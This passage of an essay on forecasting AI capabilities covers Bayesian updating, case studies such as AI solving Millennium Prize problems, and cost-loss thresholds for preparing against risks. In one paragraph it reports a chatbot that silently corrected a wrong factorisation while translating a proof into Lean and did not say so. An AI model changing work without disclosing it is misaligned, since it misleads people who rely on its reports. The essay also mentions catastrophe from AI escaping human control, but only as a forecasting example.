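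The table also shows what it means to say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim is extraordinary if its probability is very low beforehand, and evidence is extraordinary if we would almost never see it when the claim is false. Raising a claim's probability from 0.1% to 50% takes a ratio of 999. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each would be enough. The evidence doesn't have to be dramatic, and a log of 500 leases that an outside auditor has checked could have a far higher ratio than a demonstration on a stage.

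Multiplying ratios is only safe if the pieces of evidence are independent, so that each one adds new information. If two newspapers report the same demonstration, the second report's ratio depends on how it was produced. If the second newspaper copied the first, it would have printed the story whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. If it sent its own reporter, who looked for tricks, its ratio might be 1.5, which gives 24%. A planner who gave both reports the full ratio of 5 would multiply by 25 and get 51%.

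### Why the answer should be a range

Ratios are usually guesses. If the base rate could reasonably be anything from 1% to 10%, and the ratio anything from 2 to 10, the probability could be anywhere from 2% to 53%, and a planner who reports only "17%" hides that range.

The range still assumes that she has set up the calculation properly. Suppose it gives 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that she has made a basic mistake, such as choosing a useless reference class, and without the calculation she would have said 10%. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The same allowance would hardly change an estimate of 17%. So a planner should be most suspicious of her calculation when the result is close to 0% or 100%.

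### If you expect to be convinced later

Carlsmith pointed out when GPT-4 was new that people who expect to see evidence for a startling claim should already have moved part of the way toward believing it. This applies to the many people who say they will take such a claim seriously once they see a certain result, if they expect to see that result.

You can sometimes predict which way your opinion will change, because only the average of your possible future opinions, weighted by their probabilities, has to match what you believe now. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you are 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. There is also a 1% chance that it will drop to zero, so the average is still 99%.

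Carlsmith's main example is about the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. If it is, she will put the risk at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If she says 10% because the danger feels remote, she is ignoring her own expectation that GPT-6 will probably raise her estimate.

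This limits how far anyone can expect their estimate to move. Suppose your probability is p and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as high. That possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average of your possible later probabilities. The average is p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who gives a claim 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever giving it 10%. Similarly, if a sceptic is waiting for a paper in a leading journal that would raise her estimate to 1%, and she sees a 10% chance that it will appear, her estimate today can't be below 0.1%.

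Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake. In a report on AI risk, he had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together, these implied that if such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and decided that 5% was too low.

Some people should expect their estimates to rise. In an example credited to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk is 8%. If there isn't, you will soon see a sign saying so. You will probably pass that spot without seeing a sign, and your risk will then be 10%. The rise is predictable but small. Someone whose estimate jumps to 50% at that point either learned something unexpected or never believed the earlier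 number.

The method relies on your later opinion being better than your present one. People who are afraid of flying know they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on the plane, so they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. A planner who is easily impressed by demonstrations has the same problem. Carlsmith generally trusts his later opinions more, because he will have seen more evidence by then.

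### July 2025: would AI soon solve a famous open mathematical problem?

"Famous" is vague, so a planner might restate the claim as "By the end of 2027, an AI system will produce a correct solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems." The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By July 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

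One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year, or 10% over the two and a half years to the deadline. If we guess that an AI would produce one in five such solutions, the base rate is 2%.

Strong new evidence came that month, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which few mathematicians had expected. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this didn't settle the matter, because Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known answers. If the result was three times as likely in a world where AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027 as in one where it wouldn't, the 2% probability rises to about 6%.

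*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% by the end of 2024 on FrontierMath, whose problems usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. I would give this result a smaller ratio, perhaps 1.5, because it also shows skill at problems with known answers. It raises the estimate to about 8%. Other reasonable guesses about AI's share of solutions and about the ratios give estimates from 1% to 34%.

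This procedure would have matched the estimate of Todd, one of the more optimistic forecasters, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who in July 2025 predicted the coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If Schmidt would have been optimistic and Marcus dismissive whatever the truth, neither opinion should have changed a planner's estimate much.

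Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The results were not out in July 2025, so it would be unfair to expect anyone to have used them then. Grace wrote on 30 July that they should be out soon, replying to a thread started that month, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). A few weeks later, LEAP (2025) asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, as AIgazine reports, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

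Progress was much faster. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which one Princeton mathematician called arguably the best-known problem in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

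On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time, and OpenAI says they can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the proof uses an outside force to push the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The proof leaves open whether the equations can break down without such a force. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

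### Has AI really solved it?

By December 2026 the answer was probably yes, but mathematicians had not finished checking the proof. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society said the problem "may finally have been resolved" (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). A day later, the Clay Mathematics Institute described it as "apparently" settled (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). Both bodies were reacting to OpenAI's announcement, so a planner shouldn't count their statements as two further checks.

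In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. In one lemma, for example, the written proof controls a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more. They also asked a chatbot to translate a short proof containing a wrong factorisation into Lean, and it fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof of the same statement. A Lean check can therefore show that a theorem is true without showing that the accompanying paper is right.

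Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem was settled. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted before it considers a prize.

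The forecast no longer depends on Navier–Stokes alone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which he had found with Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that people have not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence. Alpöge chose the approach himself, though, so a strict judge might say that AI only helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

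If we count the forecast as true, Todd's 7% has a Brier score of 0.86 (lower is better), and the procedure's 8% is hardly better. The Olympiad result moved the procedure's estimate most, from 2% to 6%. Reaching even 50% from the 2% base rate would have taken a combined likelihood ratio of 49. A careful judge would probably have made the same two mistakes as Todd, who says he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and genuinely new ideas.

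She might also have assumed that every Millennium problem needed a brilliant new idea. In October OpenAI announced a proof of half of another, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and a committee of outside physicists accepted it in November. The proof builds on techniques from the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who thinks that ten people like the person who developed those techniques could have finished the proof by the 1990s. AI could supply that effort. Witten sees no such head start for the other half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

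Carlsmith's check would have helped a little. Suppose that in July 2025 our judge had given a 20% chance that AI would settle some well-known conjecture within a year, and would have given the Millennium claim 40% if that happened and 3% if it didn't. Her estimate should then have been 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 10%. She would still have been surprised, but she would have known that a result like the one in May 2026 should raise her estimate about fourfold.

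### 2016: would software outperform radiologists within five years?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he advised against training any more of them. A planner at the time could have split his forecast into three claims about 2021, each harder to satisfy than the last.

The easiest claim is that software would match radiologists at one common task, such as finding tumours on stored breast scans. Software had recently become about as good as people at sorting photographs, and reading a scan is a similar problem. If we start at 30% and treat that progress as four times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, we get 63%.

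Doing better than radiologists at everything they read, in ordinary hospitals, is much harder. Hospitals use different machines, and there are few scans of rare diseases to learn from. If there was a 15% chance of this given success on a single task, the overall chance was between 9% and 10%.

Hinton's advice depended on a further prediction, that hospitals would want fewer radiologists. Suppose the chance of that was 30% if software was better at everything and 3% otherwise. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a total of about 6%.

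Restating the claim therefore mattered more than any piece of evidence, because it separated a likely claim from a very unlikely one. By 2021, software had matched or beaten radiologists in some published tests on single tasks, including breast screening, but it had not taken over the job. The number of American radiologists kept growing, and the AI Forecast Ledger cites a projection that it will grow another 25.7% by 2055.

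The growth in the number of radiologists so far is only weak evidence against the claim that software has become better than they are. Suppose the number had a 60% chance of growing if the claim were true, because hospitals change slowly and patients need more scans, and an 80% chance if it were false. The ratio of those chances is 0.75, which would lower a 50% estimate that the claim is true to 43%.

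A careful judge in 2016 would still have had trouble forecasting the number of jobs for radiologists. She might have given a fall only a 6% chance but expected the number to stay level, because better software should reduce the need for people. Instead there was a shortage of radiologists. The demand for scans was at least as important as the quality of the software, and she could not have learned about that demand by studying deep learning.

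### Still open: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company may set a target it has less than an even chance of meeting, so this date is not quite a forecast. "Automated AI researcher" could also mean anything from a useful assistant to a replacement for the whole research staff. One testable version is that by 31 March 2028 an OpenAI system will complete at least half of a set of research projects without being corrected along the way. Each project would take a skilled person a month, and outside researchers would judge the results.

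Technology leaders' record on promises with deadlines gives a rough base rate. Musk met 16% of his deadlines, and one of the five settled forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger came true, so 20% is a reasonable starting probability.

The trend depends almost entirely on which measure is used. OpenAI's records of real research tasks implied a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that pace, it would reach about 23 hours by the deadline, or one-seventh of a month's work. On METR's benchmark tasks, the horizon was about a working week in September and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach roughly 1,500 hours by the deadline, or nine months' work.

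If a planner trusts the real tasks, she might consider this evidence five times as likely if the target will be missed as if it will be met, which lowers her estimate from 20% to about 5%. If she trusts the benchmark, she might consider the evidence 2.5 times as likely if the target will be met, which raises her estimate from 20% to 38%. If she gives the real tasks 70% of the weight and the benchmark 30%, her combined estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 38%, or about 15%. Reversing the weights raises it to 28%, and no other judgment in the calculation changes the result as much.

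Naam would put nearly all the weight on the real tasks. But in the mathematics forecast, Todd and others expected success on test problems to carry over to research less than it did, which is a reason to keep some weight on the benchmark. Marcus disputes this. He says there is no evidence that success on highly verifiable mathematics extends to everything else, and notes that nobody knows how many attempts failed. A computer can check a proof in Lean but not whether a research question was worth asking. Some AI research is easy to score, though, such as making a model train faster, so an automated researcher might do well at that part of the job long before it could choose its own projects.

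The planner can check her 15% estimate by imagining what she will know in October 2027. On the present trend, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would be about 12 hours by then. If it were above 40 hours, she might raise her estimate to 50%. Suppose she gives that a 20% chance and would otherwise lower her estimate to 6%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%, so her numbers are consistent. If she had put the chance of such a jump at 40%, her current estimate would have to be above 20%.

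Her most likely mistake is about who decides whether the forecast came true. OpenAI may announce in March 2028 that it has an automated researcher by its own definition, and the chance of that announcement is surely higher than 15%. She should write down separate probabilities for the announcement and for the month-long projects that outsiders judge, before either can come true.

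## How likely a claim must be before preparing pays

A planner who gives a claim a 15% chance still has to decide whether to prepare for it, because some preparations are worth making at a 1% chance and others aren't worth making even at 50%.

Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, describes a survey in which two groups gave cryonics similar odds but acted differently. He asked members of an online forum how likely cryonics, the freezing of people's brains after death in case someone later learns to revive them, was to work. Frequent users of the forum, many of whom had paid for the freezing in advance, gave it a 12% chance. A comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. Alexander thinks the comparison group had asked only whether cryonics would probably work, while the frequent users had asked whether a 12% chance was worth the price. He concedes that both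 figures may be much too high.

### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision for about a century. Richardson explains the simplest version in *Predictability and economic value*. Someone can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes. If the chance of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L.

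Preparing for an AI capability rarely prevents all the harm, so the model needs one more number. Let r be the share of the loss that preparing avoids. The average cost is then C + p(1 − r)L with preparation and pL without it. Preparing is cheaper when C is less than prL, which means when

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which preparing costs less, on average, than not preparing.

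Suppose someone claims that within two years AI will let people with no technical skill shut down a hospital's computers. A group of hospitals could spend $2 million on offline copies of patient records and drills for working without computers. An attack would cost the group $500 million, and the preparation would avoid 40% of that, or $200 million. Preparing therefore pays if the chance of such an attack is above 2/200, or 1%.

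People argue much more about p than about r, although halving either has the same effect on the decision. In the table, only r changes, while C and L stay at the hospitals' values.

| Share of the loss that preparing avoids | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 100% |

If the preparation avoids less than 0.4% of the loss, it costs more than it saves even when the attack is certain.

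Thresholds in ordinary life are often low. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios that researchers have worked out for real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A council that grits when the chance of ice is exactly 12.5% is making the right decision, even though it will grit unnecessarily on seven nights out of eight.

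Since cost-loss ratios differ, no single probability threshold suits everyone. Richardson found that five-day forecasts that predicted only rain or no rain were useless to anyone whose ratio was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6, while forecasts that gave probabilities helped a much wider range of users. An adviser who tells a minister only that a capability "is not expected" has chosen a threshold for him without knowing his ratio.

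Forecasts of rare events can also be very useful to people who can prepare at little cost, even when the forecasts have low accuracy scores. On days of very heavy rain, about 2% of the total, the forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 is no better than always giving the base rate and 1 is perfect. Yet users with very low cost-loss ratios, meaning that preparing cost them very little compared with the loss it would prevent, got up to about 60% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought them.

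The basic model assumes that people care only about average costs over many decisions. A hospital group that would go bankrupt from a $500 million loss should set its threshold for preparing below 1% probability, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

### Twenty claims at the threshold

Preparing for a claim right at the 1% threshold only breaks even on average, so a 1% chance alone doesn't justify spending $2 million. If the hospitals prepare for twenty unrelated claims, each with a chance of exactly 1% and the same costs as before, they spend $40 million. The losses they avoid average 20 × 1% × $200 million, which is also $40 million.

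Anyone who prepares for all twenty claims will probably get no benefit, because the chance that none comes true is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In the other 18% of cases, at least one comes true and the preparation saves $200 million or more.

Preparing for a claim pays only if its probability is above the threshold. If each of the twenty had a 3% chance, the same $40 million would avoid $120 million of losses on average. If the planner had overestimated and the true chance was 0.5%, she would on average spend $20 million more than she saved. This matters because people can easily produce many more startling claims.

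With a limited budget, she can rank the preparations by prL/C, the average loss avoided per dollar spent, and work down the list until the money runs out. A preparation that helps in several futures ranks higher because she pays for it once and adds up the benefits. C should include any harm the preparation itself causes and the trust she may lose if people remember a false alarm.

### When it is safe to wait

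So far the choice has been to prepare now or never, but a planner can often wait for better evidence. Waiting is safe only if the warning time is longer than the lead time. The warning time runs from when clear evidence appears to when the harm occurs, and the lead time runs from the decision to prepare to when the preparation works.

Suppose a clear warning will come if the claim is going to come true, but there is a chance s that it will come too late to prepare. Planners who wait will then pay C if the claim comes true and the warning is early enough, and suffer the avoidable loss rL if it is late. The average cost of waiting is p[(1 − s)C + s·rL], compared with C for preparing now. For the hospitals, waiting is cheaper as long as s is below these limits:

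| Chance that the claim comes true | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a late warning is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

So waiting is often sensible for an unlikely claim, but rarely for a likely one unless the planner is almost sure the warning will come in time. Waiting is less attractive than the table suggests, because real warnings are less clear and some are false.

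AI progress can leave little time to prepare. In METR's latest results, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a job requires a horizon of 160 hours, a planner who waits until AI reaches 40 hours has two doublings left, or about seven months. A preparation that takes 18 months would have to start five doublings before the 160-hour mark, when the horizon is only 5 hours and AI is still nowhere near able to do the job.

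Irreversibility can raise or lower the threshold. If the hospitals could sell their equipment for $1.5 million should the claim prove false, a false alarm would cost only $0.5 million and the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.25%. The threshold doesn't fall this way for a preparation that is hard to undo, such as a new law or a closed university department. Irreversible harm lowers the threshold, because a planner who waits can't correct her mistake after seeing the result.

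### The swine flu of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country before the next winter.

Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that one government adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. By some accounts, his colleagues rejected this because they thought distributing and injecting the vaccine would take longer than the warning they would have. In the pandemic of 1957, clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks.

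The pandemic never came. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the government stopped the programme over a possible link with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal.

The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion. If vaccinating everyone would have avoided half of a similar loss, the model implies that the chance of a pandemic had to be at least $135 million/$3,500 million, or about 4%, for the plan to make sense.

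The actual programme was a much worse bargain. Governments spent at least $124 million on it, and compensation and legal costs added roughly $100 million, yet it reached only a fifth of the population. If it would have avoided a fifth of the loss, the threshold was 224/1,400, or 16%. More people would surely have come forward if the flu had returned, so the true threshold is probably between 4% and 16%. An official who put the chance of a pandemic at 8% could therefore have been right to approve the plan, even if the programme that followed wasn't worth its cost at those odds. A planner should use the costs and benefits of the programme she is likely to get, which may be much worse than the one proposed.

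### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner wrote their account for the European Environment Agency, as part of a review of regulations that critics had called unnecessary. They collected 88 alleged false alarms and counted a case as a confirmed false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
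|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

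The other three confirmed cases were the swine flu programme, American limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, or 5%, but if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be false alarms too, the share would be 41%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of checking the record but objected that they used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few are false alarms.

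The Scientific Alliance, in a critique on the Cambridge Network website, objects that the definition leaves out scares that never led to regulation. The objection is fair, because a scare can do harm without leading to regulation. For example, no regulator restricted the MMR vaccine over the fear that it causes autism, but some parents refused it for their children. The critique wrongly includes MMR among the cases that the review called uncertain, when the review put it with the unregulated alarms.

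The 88 cases also came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so they don't show how often precautions in general turn out to be unnecessary. We also can't tell whether misses are more common, because nobody has counted them in the same way. The review does show that accusations of overreaction are often wrong or premature.

A false alarm does less harm when people have a good substitute for whatever the precaution takes away. For example, the limits on food irradiation did consumers little harm because food companies could kill or avoid germs in other ways, such as better hygiene.

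### The pandemic warning of February 2020

On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. Alexander, writing that April, concludes that predicting the scale of the pandemic was very hard. He blames journalists for treating an unproven danger as if it didn't exist, not for failing to predict the scale. He argues that if they thought there was a 10% chance of a global disaster, that should have been the headline.

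Alexander contrasts them with two writers who gave good advice without being unusually good at predicting the future. In early February Kelsey Piper wrote, wrongly, that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but she followed this with an article that rightly urged people to buy essential supplies. Zeynep Tufekci called for preparation the same month. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count that as a failure, because she had said only that the epidemic might become a disaster, and because warnings like hers may have helped contain it.

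An UnHerd article quotes the forecaster Tom Liptay as saying that governments should prepare for the "95% outcome", an unusually bad one, instead of the middle of the range. The article compares ignoring a small chance of disaster to agreeing to play Russian roulette because you have an 83% chance of surviving.

Alexander thinks a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would have justified tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing. He was writing with hindsight, and his argument is stronger for some measures than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic would cost a country $1 trillion.

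| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided in a pandemic | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying masks and tests | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| Banning large gatherings | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| Closing most workplaces for a month | $100 billion | $300 billion | 33% |

With these numbers, a government facing a 3% chance of a pandemic should have bought masks and tests. At 20%, it should also have banned large gatherings but kept workplaces open. The superforecasters' 3% was the chance of 200,000 cases within a month, so the chance of an eventual pandemic must have been higher.

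Waiting was a poor choice because the warning time was short. Alexander remembers people saying there was no reason to panic when the United States had only ten cases. If cases double every three days, ten become about 10,000 in a month, and a factory can't start making tests in that time.

### GPT-2 and the Year 2000 bug

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. The company at first published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

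The absence of misuse seems to support the many researchers who had called OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 hype, but even a small chance of serious harm could justify delaying the full model. Waiting nine months had little downside, and OpenAI could publish the model at any time. Once it did, it could not take back copies that people had already downloaded.

Delaying GPT-2's release could prevent only a little misuse. In August 2019 two graduate students announced that they had built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computation, so anyone determined to misuse one had to wait only about six months. OpenAI had probably also overestimated how much damage GPT-2 could do. It's hard to call the delay either a success or a serious mistake. AI companies have since switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution, before proving that a model needed them.

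The Year 2000 bug is harder to judge because the preparation was so large. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900 and miscalculate ages, bills or delivery dates. By common estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing such programs, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

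We would expect a quiet New Year if the repairs had worked, but also if the danger had been imaginary. Suppose a quiet New Year had a 90% chance if the danger was real and the repairs were good, and a 99% chance if there was never much danger. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should lower her estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to 48%. To learn more, she has to look at places that prepared less.

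Some evidence suggests that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. But they also benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made to their software, and they may have depended less on old computers. Some systems did fail. For months, nobody noticed that a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, was miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

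Judging the whole effort at once would hide the difference between repairing a bank's payment system and replacing every office computer. The repair was probably worth the money, since a bank that can't process payments loses a great deal within days. A planner can avoid some of the argument over whether a programme was worthwhile by working out a threshold for each part and recording, as the work goes on, how many faults it finds and what each would have done.

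### How much would safeguards help?

For most AI risks, nobody has even a rough estimate of r. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a rare attempt to get one. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. The participants gave separate answers for different AI capabilities and safeguards.

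In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% with safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

AI would therefore add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards would remove 1.1 of them. That makes r about 92% for the added risk, though the figure is approximate because it comes from differences between medians. If each life counts as $10 million, a typical value in American regulation, 100,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion. The safeguards would then prevent an average of $11 billion in losses a year. If they cost $1 billion a year, the threshold is about 9%, so a government should adopt them if it sees at least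 that much chance that the experts are right about AI's effect, even if it assumes that AI adds no risk if they are wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt the experts' numbers. Most of the experts expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had. Also, an AI that can answer questions about laboratory work may not enable a beginner to do it.

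A later experiment tested this second point directly. In mid-2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they had seen one another's forecasts by then.

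The forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would be about twice as high. If AI only doubles the experts' 0.3%, it adds 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.2. With r and the cost unchanged, the government's threshold rises from 9% to 36%, which weakens the case for safeguards but doesn't eliminate it. The trial already run used models that are now more than a year old.

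Screening DNA orders is partly an exception to this calculation. It would make an attack harder even for someone who doesn't use AI, so some of its benefit doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, because AI capabilities can arrive faster than research on their risks. Governments therefore have to compare lead time with warning time for AI as a whole.

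Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding evidence first can delay action that is already needed. Tobacco companies delayed action for decades by calling for more research. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence themselves, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A government that won't regulate without evidence, and can't get that evidence without regulating, will keep waiting. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, including registers of powerful models, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

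Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the harm a policy does to the people it restricts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability have to be able to explain it to the public. This matters most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. Limits on publishing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would burden the people and companies that use such models, who may not believe in the danger the limits are meant to prevent.

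Their other objection is about very large losses. If L is the loss from human extinction, counting everyone who might otherwise have lived, then C/(rL) is close to zero and almost any measure seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up for it. They see the same problem even if only the billions of people alive today are counted, because a 1% risk would still seem to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, though nobody can show that the 1% is right.

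This objection also applies to the cost-loss model, but the model shows that the problem lies in estimating r. A huge L magnifies mistakes about r as well as the benefits of a good measure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, r is negative. If a restriction is equally likely to reduce the loss by 1% or to increase it by 1%, its average r is zero, and no value of L can justify it. Someone who cites enormous stakes therefore still has to show that the proposed measure would help. One reader of the essay made a related point, that a government can't learn from a probability of doom what a particular policy would change.

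The argument from legitimacy also has a gap, because a government's decision to wait needs a public justification too. Waiting exposes people to a risk they never agreed to run. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, which Narayanan and Kapoor's test doesn't guarantee.

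The two sides agree on more preparations than you would expect from their arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private organisations using forecasts, so they wouldn't object to a hospital group spending its own $2 million because of a 1% risk. They accept forecasts as a basis for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also call for better monitoring of how AI fails in practice, which is close to what Casper and his co-authors propose.

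They disagree about measures that stop people from building or publishing AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such measures on present evidence. Casper and his co-authors don't ask for a halt either, but they don't accept uncertainty about a risk as a reason to leave it unregulated. A planner who wants such a restriction needs publicly defensible estimates of both p and r, but one who wants incident reports or offline patient records can go ahead without resolving this disagreement.

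## Setting thresholds and responses in advance

A hospital group that waits for clearer evidence should decide beforehand what would count as clear. Otherwise people will repeat the same argument after every new test result, and often they will be the people who would have to pay for any response. The group can settle the question early with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specific measure if tests find a specific capability.

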